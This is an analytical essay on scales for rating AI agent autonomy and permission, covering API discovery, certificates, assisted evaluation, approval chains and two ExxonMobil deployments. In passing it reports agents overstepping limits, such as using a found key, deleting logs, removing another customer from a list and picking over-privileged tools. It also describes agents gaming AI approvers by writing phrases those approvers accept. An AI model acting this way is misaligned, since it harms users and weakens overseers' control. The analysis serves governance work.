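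The refund agent could choose the right refund tool but give it the wrong order number. Anthropic names wrong tools and wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially when two tools have similar names, such as one that notifies a user and one that notifies a whole channel. In its internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

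### Finding an API that nobody connected

None of these tests covers run-time discovery. *API Discovery and Authentication for AI Agents* (Hugo, 2025) proposes a way for agents to do this using existing web standards. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft dates from October 2025, has no official standing, and has an expiry date of 30 April 2026.

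Hugo divides the work into three stages. In the first, the agent requests a catalogue of a company's APIs from a fixed location on the company's website. In the second, it follows a link to an OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of the operations an API offers and the inputs each one needs. If there is no catalogue, the agent may try the addresses where companies usually keep OpenAPI documents.

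The third stage is authorisation through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a service issue tokens giving other software limited access. The agent looks up which methods the service supports for getting a token. In one, a person logs in through a web page and agrees to the access. Another is for devices without a proper keyboard. In a third, called the client credentials grant, the agent acts on its own behalf, so no user has to agree during the run.

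Hugo's claim that these stages cover everything an agent needs to use an API seems too strong. The agent must already know whose website to visit, and the draft doesn't cover opening an account or paying. Under the client credentials grant, someone must also register the agent's software with the service beforehand.

MCP's July 2026 release began phasing out a method by which software registers itself with a service on the spot, replacing it with a published description of the software that the service can look up. The release also ties the credentials from registration to the service that issued them, so the software can't reuse them elsewhere. These changes help a service identify the software calling it, but they don't set up a customer account for the shop or pay a bill.

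The draft also does not help an agent judge whether the API returns accurate data. Its security section relies on OAuth, which limits what a token holder may do but does not protect against a service that returns false tracking data.

### A scale based on program flow

The best-known scale of this kind comes from Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. It ranks systems by how far the model's output controls the flow of the program. In paraphrase, it has five levels:

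- **Simple processor:** The model has no effect on the program's flow.
- **Router:** The model decides which branch the program takes.
- **Tool call:** The model chooses a function and its arguments.
- **Multi-step agent:** The model decides what to do next and whether to continue.
- **Fully autonomous agent:** The model creates and executes new code.

The scale has no level for finding an unfamiliar API. If the refund agent finds the courier's API and calls it through a general web-request tool, it has written no code, so it is still a multi-step agent, the same level as an agent with a fixed list of three tools. An Anthropic feature lets Claude write a short program that calls several tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code. The program can call only the tools the developer has allowed. Claude then counts as a fully autonomous agent under the wording of the top level,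 although it can use no more tools than before. Mitchell and colleagues add in their introduction that a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude Claude's sandboxed program. Their table of levels omits this condition.

*On Agency, A Floor-by-Floor Guide to AI Agents*, by the blogger viveksgag, does include discovery in its scale. The levels run from fixed scripts through "tool-input", "tool-choice" and "tool-discovery" to human agency. A program that always posts a comment but lets a model write the text is on the first AI level, while Mitchell and colleagues would call it a simple processor. The blogger knew of no real system at the discovery level and took an example from a television series, in which an AI sets up a front company to acquire payphone networks. An agent that looks up a courier's tracking API also fits the definition,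 because it seeks out and uses a tool that its developer did not choose.

Neither scale is an accepted standard. Mitchell and colleagues built theirs to argue against full autonomy. They examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety, change from level to level, and concluded that risks to people grow as users hand over control. They argue that at the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can access, so they can contain a security problem, for example by blocking contact with outside parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can cause breaches that its developers didn't foresee. It might also do harm by combining steps that are harmless individually, or build a process that gets around a guardrail. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these harms. They accept semi-autonomous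 agents as long as people can still override them.

The claim about benefits is the weaker half of the argument in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed". The paper's summary lists assistance, efficiency and relevance among the benefits that may increase with autonomy. The paper could argue that a multi-step agent already provides most of these, but it would need to show this. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The case supports human checks on grave decisions, but it doesn't show that the danger begins when software writes its own code, because those warning computers didn't write theirs.

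The main reply is that the environment and the credential can limit the harm, whatever the model decides. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) responds directly to Mitchell and colleagues by defending agents that act within the authority a user has delegated, with authenticated credentials and a duty of loyalty to that user, though it concedes that serious dangers remain. In *The Path Toward a Truly Agentic Future*, Sandoval (2026) describes a narrow form of such a credential, a token that allows one action on one API, expires automatically, and can't be renewed by the agent.

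A closed environment works in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that limiting what an agent can directly affect, for example by preventing it from posting to the internet, makes it much easier to oversee. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw, an agent system that runs tools in a sandbox where they can contact only approved web addresses. The sandbox doesn't cover tools that the agent reaches through an MCP server, so it leaves any limits on those to the server's owner.

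This reply is a good objection to a scale that puts all code-writing agents at the top, because code that can reach no outside address and has no credential can do little harm outside its sandbox. But an approved list and a narrow token are constraints that people set, so anyone who makes this reply accepts much of what Mitchell and colleagues want. The remaining dispute is over agents that can get new credentials or contact new addresses by themselves, and the case for keeping a person involved with those agents looks strong.

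Even when a person issues a token that allows only refunds, an AI system can still use it to send hundreds of wrong ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that narrow permissions do not by themselves establish safety, and that broader access may be justified where other controls work. It adds that both judgements need evidence about the particular deployment.

### The courier's API

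Suppose the refund agent is at A3 and its host includes web search and a general tool for web requests. A customer writes that she has returned a €60 coat through the small courier. The shop's own records don't show whether the coat has reached the warehouse.

The agent searches for the courier's website, finds the API catalogue there and follows the link to the description of a tracking operation. The operation requires a parcel number and a postcode, which are both in the order record. The API is free and requires no credential or account. The agent calls it, receives the answer "delivered" and refunds the €60.

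| | Before the agent finds the API | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approval level | A3 | A3 |
| Refund limits | €100 each, €50,000 a day | €100 each, €50,000 a day |
| Services the agent contacts | Those the developer connected | Those, plus the courier |
| Who receives customers' details | Services the shop chose | Those, plus whoever runs the API |
| Evidence for a refund | The shop's records | The shop's records and the courier's answer |

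The approval level is unchanged because the agent was already allowed to make calls and send small refunds without approval. But its reach has grown, because it now sends customers' details to a service that nobody at the shop has vetted and uses that service's answers to help decide who gets money. A genuine courier already has the parcel number and postcode, but a fraudster running a copy of the courier's website would get them from the agent.

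The courier could also cause losses by accident. For example, its API might mark a parcel as "delivered" when it reaches the courier's own depot, days before it reaches the warehouse. If 20 customers a day each return a €60 coat through this courier, the agent pays out €1,200 a day before anyone has checked that the coats are back. Each refund is under €100 and the total is far below €50,000, so neither limit stops the payments.

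Putting the agent at A2 would help less than it seems. An employee would approve each refund, but the call to the courier only reads data, so the agent would make it without approval. The employee would then see a note that the courier has confirmed delivery, but nothing would show that the agent had found this source an hour earlier.

A narrow credential wouldn't solve the problem either. If the courier required a token, limiting it to tracking would prevent the agent from booking or cancelling parcels, but the shop would still receive the misleading "delivered". As Surapani and colleagues point out, a service that an agent calls can also be a source of untrusted content. A rule that an employee must approve every new credential would never apply to an open API, which doesn't require one. Sandoval argues that reading public data from a public API shouldn't trigger human review, because any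 outsider could do the same. That is reasonable for reading alone, but the shop's agent, unlike an outsider, also sends refunds based on what the API returns.

With a list of approved addresses, the agent would have to stop and ask before using the courier's API, whether or not the API needs a credential. An employee could then check who runs the API and what "delivered" means. At €20 an hour, half an hour of checking costs €10, the same as one day of reviewing those 20 refunds at €0.50 each. After that, the courier's API is on the supplied list, and the agent can use it without asking again until the courier changes it. "A3 for refunds up to €100, using only APIs that an employee has vetted" would describe both this agent's autonomy and its reach.

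## Five levels named after the user's role

The scale by Feng and colleagues has five levels, each named after the user's role. It covers who plans the work and whether an employee can take it over halfway through, which a rating such as "A3 for refunds up to €100, using only APIs that an employee has vetted" doesn't record. Later frameworks have adopted the scale, including *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), but it is not an accepted standard.

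| Level and user's role | Who plans | Can the user take over? | When the agent asks | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | The user | The user is in charge throughout | Before acting on any suggestion of its own | Everything; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| L2 Collaborator | Both | Yes, at any point | Often, as the two divide the work and report progress | The plan, the agent's work and who does which task |
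| L3 Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Perhaps not | When it needs expertise, preferences or missing information | Pausing the agent, requesting changes, having steps rerun |
| L4 Approver | The agent | Not part of the role | When it is stuck, lacks a credential or reaches a consequential action | Approving or rejecting, and choosing beforehand what needs approval |
| L5 Observer | The agent | No | Never | An emergency off-switch; the user can also read the logs |

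The scale separates cases that approval levels treat alike. At A2 on the trading scale, every refund waits for an employee. That employee may be an operator, who reads the complaint, decides on a refund and tells the agent to prepare it, or an approver, who first sees the case when the agent proposes a €60 refund.

Readers can misread the role names because an older scale by Morris and colleagues uses "consultant" and "collaborator" to describe the AI. Lassiter and Bent compare the two scales. In the older one, an AI consultant does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant and the agent runs the project.

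### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At every level, the agent has the same model and can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate the programs on a computer it shares with the user. The levels are easiest to tell apart when a source requires a login or an analysis tool requires an API key.

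At L1, the user decides to look for published reports first and examine data later. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user presses a button, and completes lines of code. The example has no login screen at this level, but the user would handle any login because they do the browsing.

At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. In the example, the user delegates reading and summarising to the agent but handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. The user can also take over if the agent starts searching in circles or inventing references.

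The L3 agent plans and carries out most of the work. If the user wants to see the research questions before data analysis begins, the agent rewrites the plan accordingly. The user comments on the agent's document but may be unable to edit it. When a source needs sign-in details that only the user has, the agent stops and asks for them.

At L4, the user can specify in advance that every login screen needs approval. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments, collects its sources, and asks the user for credentials to those with login screens. It skips other articles it can't open. Later it tries an analysis tool that requires an API key. If the user doesn't supply or create one, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool.

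The L5 agent turns the request into a finished report, with code and charts, and can't ask anyone for a password. Feng and colleagues write that such an agent keeps trying solutions until it gets past an obstacle, or changes its approach to avoid it. It might use free government data instead, open an account in the user's name, or use a key it finds in a file on the shared computer. The scale doesn't distinguish between these solutions, because it measures the user's involvement, not what the agent may do on its own.

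L3 and L4 are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues say that an L4 agent contacts the user only to resolve blockers, yet their L4 agent also asks the user to confirm that the report should be a casual document with bullet points, which is a matter of taste rather than a blocker. They explain that an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while the L4 agent picks a format and asks for a yes or no. The refund agent would ask "How should we compensate this customer?" at L3 and "Refund €60?" at L4.

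As of June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Gemini Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4. One of their two L5 examples, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft, which fits their view that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment.

### Autonomy as a design decision

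The example supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, by keeping the model, tools and computer fixed. A weak agent can work alone if its task is simple and well defined, while a highly capable one may have to consult its user before each action.

An experiment with other researchers' agents supports the claim but also shows that the choice of level can reduce performance. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with different amounts of human participation, using another model to play the human. GPT-4.1 completed 13.3% of 30 research tasks alone, 66.7% when it and the simulated person worked as equal partners, and 70% when the person also volunteered relevant information. But Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, completed 1.7% of the coding tasks both alone and with a partner. Developers can therefore choose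 any level, but how well the agent works at that level depends on its capability.

The user often has no say in the choice of autonomy level. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person working with an AI system may not have made it or be responsible for the consequences. In the shop, a manager could turn the customer-service staff from collaborators into approvers. The staff would still be the agent's users, and they might be blamed for a bad refund they had 29 seconds to consider.

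### When the user is another agent

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so an AI system can be a user. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent doesn't become a user if it asks the chatbot a follow-up question, because it didn't start the exchange.

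Suppose the shop adds a manager agent that hands complaints to the refund agent and approves each refund. The refund agent is at L4 because its user approves its consequential calls, but that user is the manager agent, so a refund can be approved without a person seeing it. Whether people supervise the work depends on the manager agent's own level. If it is at L4 and passes refunds above €60 to an employee, people approve the large refunds. If it is at L5, no person approves any refund, and the two agents together are fully autonomous even though the refund agent has an approver.

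OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different arrangement, in which a second agent can replace the person who approves requests from Codex, the company's coding agent. When Codex needs to do something outside its sandbox, such as contact a blocked address, the reviewing agent reads a shortened transcript and the exact request, then approves or denies it. After a denial, Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. Three denials in a row interrupt the run. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewing agent examines the retry too and may deny it, so the user doesn't always have the final say.

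OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The description is accurate about permission, because the sandbox has the same limits as before. But human involvement has fallen steeply. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests.

Oddly, this definition of a user counts an agent's approvals as user involvement only if that agent issued the request. The reviewing agent didn't issue the request, so Codex counts as more autonomous when that agent replaces the person. The shop's manager agent did issue the request, so the refund agent stays at L4 with no person involved. A rating would be more informative if it also showed whether the approver is a person.

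An AI approver isn't necessarily worse than a human one, since people often approve actions without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a company study in which an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and a refund that looks routine but rests on a false premise is harder to catch.

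*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes how this could go wrong. An agent that treats approval as success checks its work against what its supervisor will accept rather than against the task. Each additional agent in the chain adds another layer of this problem. If the manager agent approves any refund whose note mentions confirmed delivery, the refund agent can succeed by writing that phrase. The staff then see an approved refund, with no sign that the coat is missing.

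*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that in a long chain, each party should monitor the next one's ability to monitor. Employees would then check how well the manager agent checks refunds, which takes less time than checking the refunds themselves. They would need records that give testable reasons, such as "refunded because the warehouse scanned the parcel on Tuesday" rather than "refunded in line with policy". Sampling these records would help staff find bad patterns, but this review happens after payment and doesn't restore human approval beforehand.

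### Autonomy certificates

If a shop buys a refund agent from another company, it has to rely on the developer's claim about the agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. An independent body would issue the certificate, and other developers and agents could read it. That body might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI models, or a company.

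The developer would first submit a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model the autonomy case on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. The independent body would then run private tests and, if the agent passed, certify it at the level in the case. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

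A certificate could help safety testers choose what to examine, such as long-term planning in an L4 or L5 agent, or the parts of an L2 or L3 agent that determine when to consult the user. It could also help developers decide which agents to combine. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions that never come, while a group of L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

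The level on a certificate doesn't indicate how much damage an agent can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels, treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. One L4 agent might send €60 refunds and another might delete customer accounts, so a buyer would also have to read the agent's list of tools.

Changing the tools or the environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent may need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also change how it divides work with its user. In either case the developer would repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change was small.

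### Certifying an agent that finds new APIs

This renewal rule is hard to apply to run-time discovery, because it is unclear whether the refund agent's tools change when it finds the courier's tracking API. If the tool is the general one for sending web requests, nothing has changed, and the certificate stays valid even though nobody tested the agent with this courier. If the courier's API counts as a new tool, the certificate lapses in the middle of a complaint. An agent that found one new API a day would then almost never hold a valid certificate if renewal took a week.

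*A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents in energy systems, recommends that operators revalidate an agent's autonomy whenever its memory or set of tools changes, because the system in service is then no longer the one they tested. This strict rule may suit a power grid, where people can plan most changes, but it would rule out an agent whose job includes finding APIs.

Certifying limits instead of a list of tools looks more workable. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "operational envelope" that states what an agent may do, where it may reason, which conditions must always hold and which regulations apply. A run complies only if every step does. The refund agent's envelope might let it read from any public API but forbid it to pay a refund that depends on an unvetted source. The agent could then find the courier's API without losing its certificate,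 but it would have to stop before paying a refund based on that API's "delivered" response. Enforcing this rule would be difficult because the host would need to track which sources had influenced the model's request.

The certifying body could test for such behaviour by adding unfamiliar APIs, some of them misleading, to its test environment and checking whether the agent stops where it should. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly argues that certification should examine whether an agent stays within its authorised limits as well as whether it finishes the task. It also proposes separate certification for each kind of task, so that an agent certified to compare products isn't automatically allowed to buy them.

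No test can include every API that an agent might find, so the certificate must also be able to lapse. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn a level for one class of tasks and lose it automatically when repeated tests or results in actual use get worse. Someone must also decide what happens to unfinished work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes its own certificate for agents, but lists the rules for emergency revocation and for an agent's behaviour during suspension as unsolved problems.

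The best available arrangement is probably a certificate that covers a bounded class of APIs and requires the agent to ask a person about anything outside it. An L5 agent has nobody to ask, so it would have to do without any API outside that class. The certificate could therefore cover full autonomy or open-ended discovery, but not both.

### Assisted evaluation, round by round

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent attempts a set of tasks while a user, either a person or another AI system, is available to help. The testers first choose a success threshold, *T*. They then allow more help in each round until the agent reaches *T*, and use the logs of that help to determine the level.

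The table applies the procedure to 100 test complaints for the refund agent, using invented results and a threshold of 90. Feng and colleagues specify the help given in the first three rounds, and the help in the last two follows from their descriptions of L2 and L1.

| Round | What the user may do | Level if the agent reaches *T* | Complaints handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | L5 | 78 |
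| 2 | Approve or reject actions | L4 | 85 |
| 3 | Also give advice and preferences | L3 | 92 |
| 4 | Also share tasks and take over | L2 | Not needed |
| 5 | Also plan and direct the work | L1 | Not needed |

The agent reaches the threshold in round three, so it is at L3. With a threshold of 80 it would be at L4, and with 75 it would be at L5. To save money, testers can start at the level they expect, then give the agent less help if it succeeds and more if it fails.

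The rounds can reveal a risk that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Feng and colleagues note that corporate safety frameworks, including Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, used an agent's ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as generating its own revenue, as a threshold for risk. Suppose an L5 agent earns money by itself, and an L4 agent fails alone but would succeed after one simple approval from its user. The two agents pose similar risks, and an assisted evaluation would show this in round two. The risks are most similar when users approve without reading or want the agent to do harm, because the approval is still a real barrier if the user would refuse it.

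### Does the test measure capability?

The procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, so it seems to measure capability. Suppose the shop installs a better model that handles 94 of the 100 complaints correctly in round one. The test now places the agent at L5, even if it still consults an available employee about every unusual complaint. If the shop instead deployed the old model with nobody to answer its questions, that agent would operate at L5 but test at L3. Both results are wrong under Feng and colleagues' own definition, which concerns how developers design the agent to operate.

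The test does detect a design choice when the software enforces it. If the host never sends a refund without a click, the agent fails round one no matter how good its model is. But an agent that usually asks, and continues when nobody answers, can pass round one and be rated L5.

A defender of the test could reply that it should count the help an agent requests, not the help it needs. Feng and colleagues use both descriptions, apparently without noticing that they differ. The difference can be large. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested an agent on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model. The agent got 42.6% of the tasks right but asked for help in only 4.3% of them, so it failed about 93 tasks and asked for help in about seven. Counting requests would therefore give testers information that a success rate can't.

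Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, give stronger support for this reply. They removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time when it had all the information from the start, and 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86% to 5.3%. Both models date from early 2026 and newer ones may do better, but the drop shows that an agent can be capable of doing a task and still be bad at recognising when it needs help.

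Even so, the test doesn't measure design alone, because asking at the right time is also a skill, one that Trinh and colleagues improved in a smaller model through training. A developer can instruct an agent to consult its user, but an agent that doesn't detect missing information won't do so, and in practice it will run at a higher level than the developer intended.

The best available reply is to use the test for a narrower purpose. Feng and colleagues start by asking which level a developer could plausibly build an autonomy case around, and how anyone else could verify the developer's claim. Finding the least help an agent needs answers the first question, because it identifies the highest level at which the agent still works well enough. Verifying the claim requires a different test. The independent body would run the agent with the same settings as in service, and record when it asks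 the user and what it does if the user refuses or doesn't reply. A certificate could then state both results, such as "works unaided" and "asks before every refund" for the shop's agent with the better model.

Even the narrower test works only if more help never makes an agent worse. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intervention could make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Wu and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 from equal partnership to the setting in which the simulated person volunteers information. Across 145 coding and research tasks, the model then completed 27 that it had previously failed and failed 13 that it had previously completed. An agent could therefore fail with an adviser and pass with an approver, who helps less. Testers who started at L3 would then add help and never try the round that the agent could pass. Running all five rounds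 and publishing every score would avoid this, though it would cost more. It would also cover agents that may not reach the threshold in any round, such as Llama-3.1-8B, for which the procedure has no level.

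## Capability and permission rated separately: two ExxonMobil systems

Autonomy is hard to separate from capability in Feng and colleagues' test. In July 2026, staff at the oil company ExxonMobil published a framework that rates each system's capability from C1 to C5 and, separately, its allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. Allowed autonomy is how independently the company permits the system to work in a particular job.

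Many earlier methods merged capability and permission. Lassiter and Bent note that the scale by Morris and colleagues links higher autonomy to growing capability, and that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A good benchmark score can then look like a reason to remove the supervisor. *ARC* (2026), a governance framework for robots, calls this a category error because a robot's capability is the same wherever it works, while its permission depends on the setting and the people around it. A robot allowed to run a warehouse alone isn't automatically allowed to work as independently in a care home.

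### Two ladders and a ceiling

The ExxonMobil levels are as follows, in paraphrase.

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Allowed autonomy: what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1: Performs a narrow function, such as forecasting a market with one statistical model | A1: Carries out small tasks on request |
| 2 | C2: Plans and acts to a limited extent, such as running that model and weighing its forecast against market sentiment | A2: Analyses and recommends, while people take the consequential actions |
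| 3 | C3, "junior operator": Completes a task that a person defines, such as analysing a dataset, and writes the code for it | A3: Acts while a supervisor watches the results, approves consequential actions and can step in |
| 4 | C4, "senior operator": Plans and completes an open-ended job, such as building a market report | A4: Completes open-ended jobs unsupervised |
| 5 | C5, manager: Works independently for long periods, monitoring itself and adapting | A5: Runs operations under delegated authority |

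Neither ladder is an accepted standard, and ExxonMobil's staff expect other companies to draw the boundaries differently. The labels also have different meanings in the trading profile. An A3 system at ExxonMobil must wait for approval of consequential actions, which makes it closer to A2 in Shajari.

A company using the framework first rates the system's capability, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy, so a C4 system may run at A4 at most. The company then considers the risk of the job, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who will be accountable for the results, and lowers the permitted level if these give it reason to. It may deploy the system at the ceiling if it understands the risks well and manages them adequately.

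The ceiling makes sense for difficult jobs but is too strict for easy ones. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which does sums unsupervised, would probably be rated C1 or C2, so a strict ceiling would require a person to supervise its arithmetic. Rating capability relative to the job would avoid this, since the agent is fully capable of its one task.

### The data-repair system

The first deployment finds and repairs gaps in the data on a large platform that receives live readings from drilling sensors. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent passes the work to four specialised agents. Two look for gaps in different data stores, one reads job logs, and one handles data quality. The system can also start a backfill job, which loads missing records into the database.

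When an engineer asks the system to "find and fix data gaps", it finds a gap, checks the logs for the cause, and starts a repair job. It is at C4 because it plans and coordinates these steps. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor itself and adapt. Its developers also limited each specialised agent to about three or four reasoning steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains.

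The company runs this C4 system at A3, so a person monitors the outcomes and approves consequential actions. An unsupervised backfill job could corrupt data that other systems use, introduce unnoticed errors, or waste a lot of computing power. ExxonMobil's staff consider A3 safe enough because people can check a repair against the source data, the reasoning chains are short, and repairs are reversible. They would also accept A2, where the system recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out.

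### The oilfield adviser

The second system advises engineers who work on unconventional oil and gas fields and review about 20,000 written field reports a year. Its specialised agents search databases and operating procedures, interpret equipment drawings, look for signs of failure, and calculate what size equipment a well needs. ExxonMobil's staff rate it C3, with some early signs of C4. Like the data-repair system, it has several agents, but it sends each question to one of them rather than planning a chain of work across them.

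The system runs at A2. It analyses reports and recommends findings, but people make all consequential decisions, and it takes no action on physical or production systems. One reason is that nobody can check its advice against an independent record of the right answer. Its calculation tools can verify that a recommended pump size fits the physics of the well, but whether the pump is a good choice may depend on an engineer's experience. The other reason is that mistakes are hard to undo, since the company can't reverse a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well.

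At A2, a mistake first appears as a bad recommendation, which an engineer may catch, depending on their attention and expertise. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, suggests rotating the people who approve actions and testing them regularly on cases with known answers. These cases would be harder to assemble for the oilfield adviser than for the data-repair system, because the adviser's questions often have no independently confirmed answer.

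### Why the whole system gets the rating

Each specialised agent in the data-repair system is at C3 rather than C4 by itself, but together the agents can take a broad goal and carry it through to a repair. ExxonMobil's staff rate the system as a whole because its behaviour comes from how the agents work together.

For authorisation, the World Economic Forum also treats a group of cooperating agents as one system. It warns that a group could break the company's rules even if every agent in it passed its own checks. In the data-repair system, for example, one agent might correctly report a gap and another correctly run the requested repair, but the supervisor agent might have matched that repair to the wrong gap.

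A company that rates the whole system still has to decide separately what each agent should be allowed to call. The agents that look for gaps only need to read data, so they need no credential for starting a backfill job. The World Economic Forum's guide limits an agent that receives work from another to the permissions both agents hold.

### How long an error stays reversible

ExxonMobil's staff call the repair actions reversible, but they also say the actions need supervision because a bad repair could do lasting damage. Both can be true, because whether a repair can be reversed depends on how soon someone notices the problem.

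Suppose a sensor feed fails between 2 and 4 a.m. and the system fills the gap with readings from the wrong well. If an engineer notices at 5 a.m., deleting the records and running the job again solves the problem. But if a maintenance program reads the false data at 6 a.m. and sends a crew to a healthy pump at 7 a.m., correcting the database won't recover the time the crew lost. Labeling this repair "reversible until 6 a.m." would be more useful than labeling it "reversible", and would also show the supervisor when it must be checked by.

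It also matters who can reverse the action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user. The assistant couldn't put the customer back, even though deleting a name from a list seems easy to undo.

### Why A2 isn't simply more than A1

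An A1 system carries out small tasks, while an A2 system only advises, so a higher number doesn't always mean more power to act. A company that exempted everything up to A2 from a security review, assuming these systems only give advice, would also exempt A1 systems that change things.

Shajari compares permissions more exactly. One set of permissions, *A*, is contained in another, *B*, written A ⪯ B, if *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any respect. *B* then allows every request that *A* allows. Sometimes neither set contains the other. For example, one agent may restart a failed job but read only that job's log, while another may read all 20,000 field reports but change nothing. Replacing the first agent's permissions with the second's removes one power and adds another, so the change is neither a promotion nor a demotion.

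The World Economic Forum's distinction between autonomy and authority helps explain the order of ExxonMobil's levels. In its terms, autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal and acts without a person directing it at the time. Authority is the set of permissions it holds, such as reading, writing or making payments. An A2 system can have more freedom in how it reaches its advice than an A1 system has in doing a small task, but less authority to change anything. The A ladder seems to rank systems mainly by how much judgement the company hands over, at least at the bottom. A separate list of permitted calls would make each system's authority clear.

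### How much the two deployments prove

Both systems run one level below the ceiling set by their capability ratings, so the ceiling didn't determine either result. If another assessor had rated the oilfield adviser C4, the same concerns about checking and reversing its advice would still have put it at A2. The capability rating mainly shows that the company chose to restrict a system that could do more. The rating would affect the outcome if a manager wanted to run a C3 system at A4, which the framework forbids.

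The evidence is also thin because ExxonMobil's staff rated their own employer's systems. They leave it to future work to evaluate more applications and examine how judgements about levels vary. A good test would be to give several teams the same system descriptions, have them rate the systems independently, and compare the results. If one team chose A2 and another A4 for the same data-repair system, managers could use the framework to describe the disagreement, but it would not help them much in resolving it.

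Measurable conditions would also make promotion easier to judge. ExxonMobil's staff would allow parts of the oilfield adviser to move to A3 as automatic checks for narrow, reversible tasks improve. *ARC* requires a robot to complete more supervised hours, need fewer interventions and have more dependable fallbacks before it moves to a higher level. A similar rule could let the data-repair system restart a certain type of job without approval after, say, 500 supervised repairs with no more than two corrections. If those repairs were all easy, though, they would reveal little about how the system handles difficult ones.

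### Assigned levels and enforced levels

A company can assign a system an advice-only level, but it enforces that level only when credentials and software stop the system from doing anything else. If the refund agent were recorded as "advice only" while its host still held a credential for sending refunds, only the agent's instructions and behaviour would keep it within its assigned level.

Companies can often rely on such informal limits with employees. Shajari notes that an employee may have access and formal permission to do something but refrain because it is inappropriate or needs a second opinion. Professional duties and the risk of losing a job reinforce that judgement, but software doesn't respond to them in the same way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from four other countries, describes an agent that installs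 security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its broad permissions allow it to.

Experiments also suggest that a company shouldn't leave the choice to the model. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, ran 544 simulated tasks in which an agent could use any of three narrow tools or three more powerful ones. Every tool could complete the task, but the narrow ones sometimes returned temporary errors. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, while three did so in under 10%. GPT-5.2, one of those three, chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but in 13 it switched to one after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. A data-repair agent might use an administrator's tool just because a connection failed twice.

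*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that, in a test of eight models on the same tasks, stating each tool's level of privilege in its description reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. In the best case, combining these descriptions with an instruction to use the least powerful tool raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. This is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but the agent still either failed to finish almost half the tasks or completed them with a powerful tool it didn't need.

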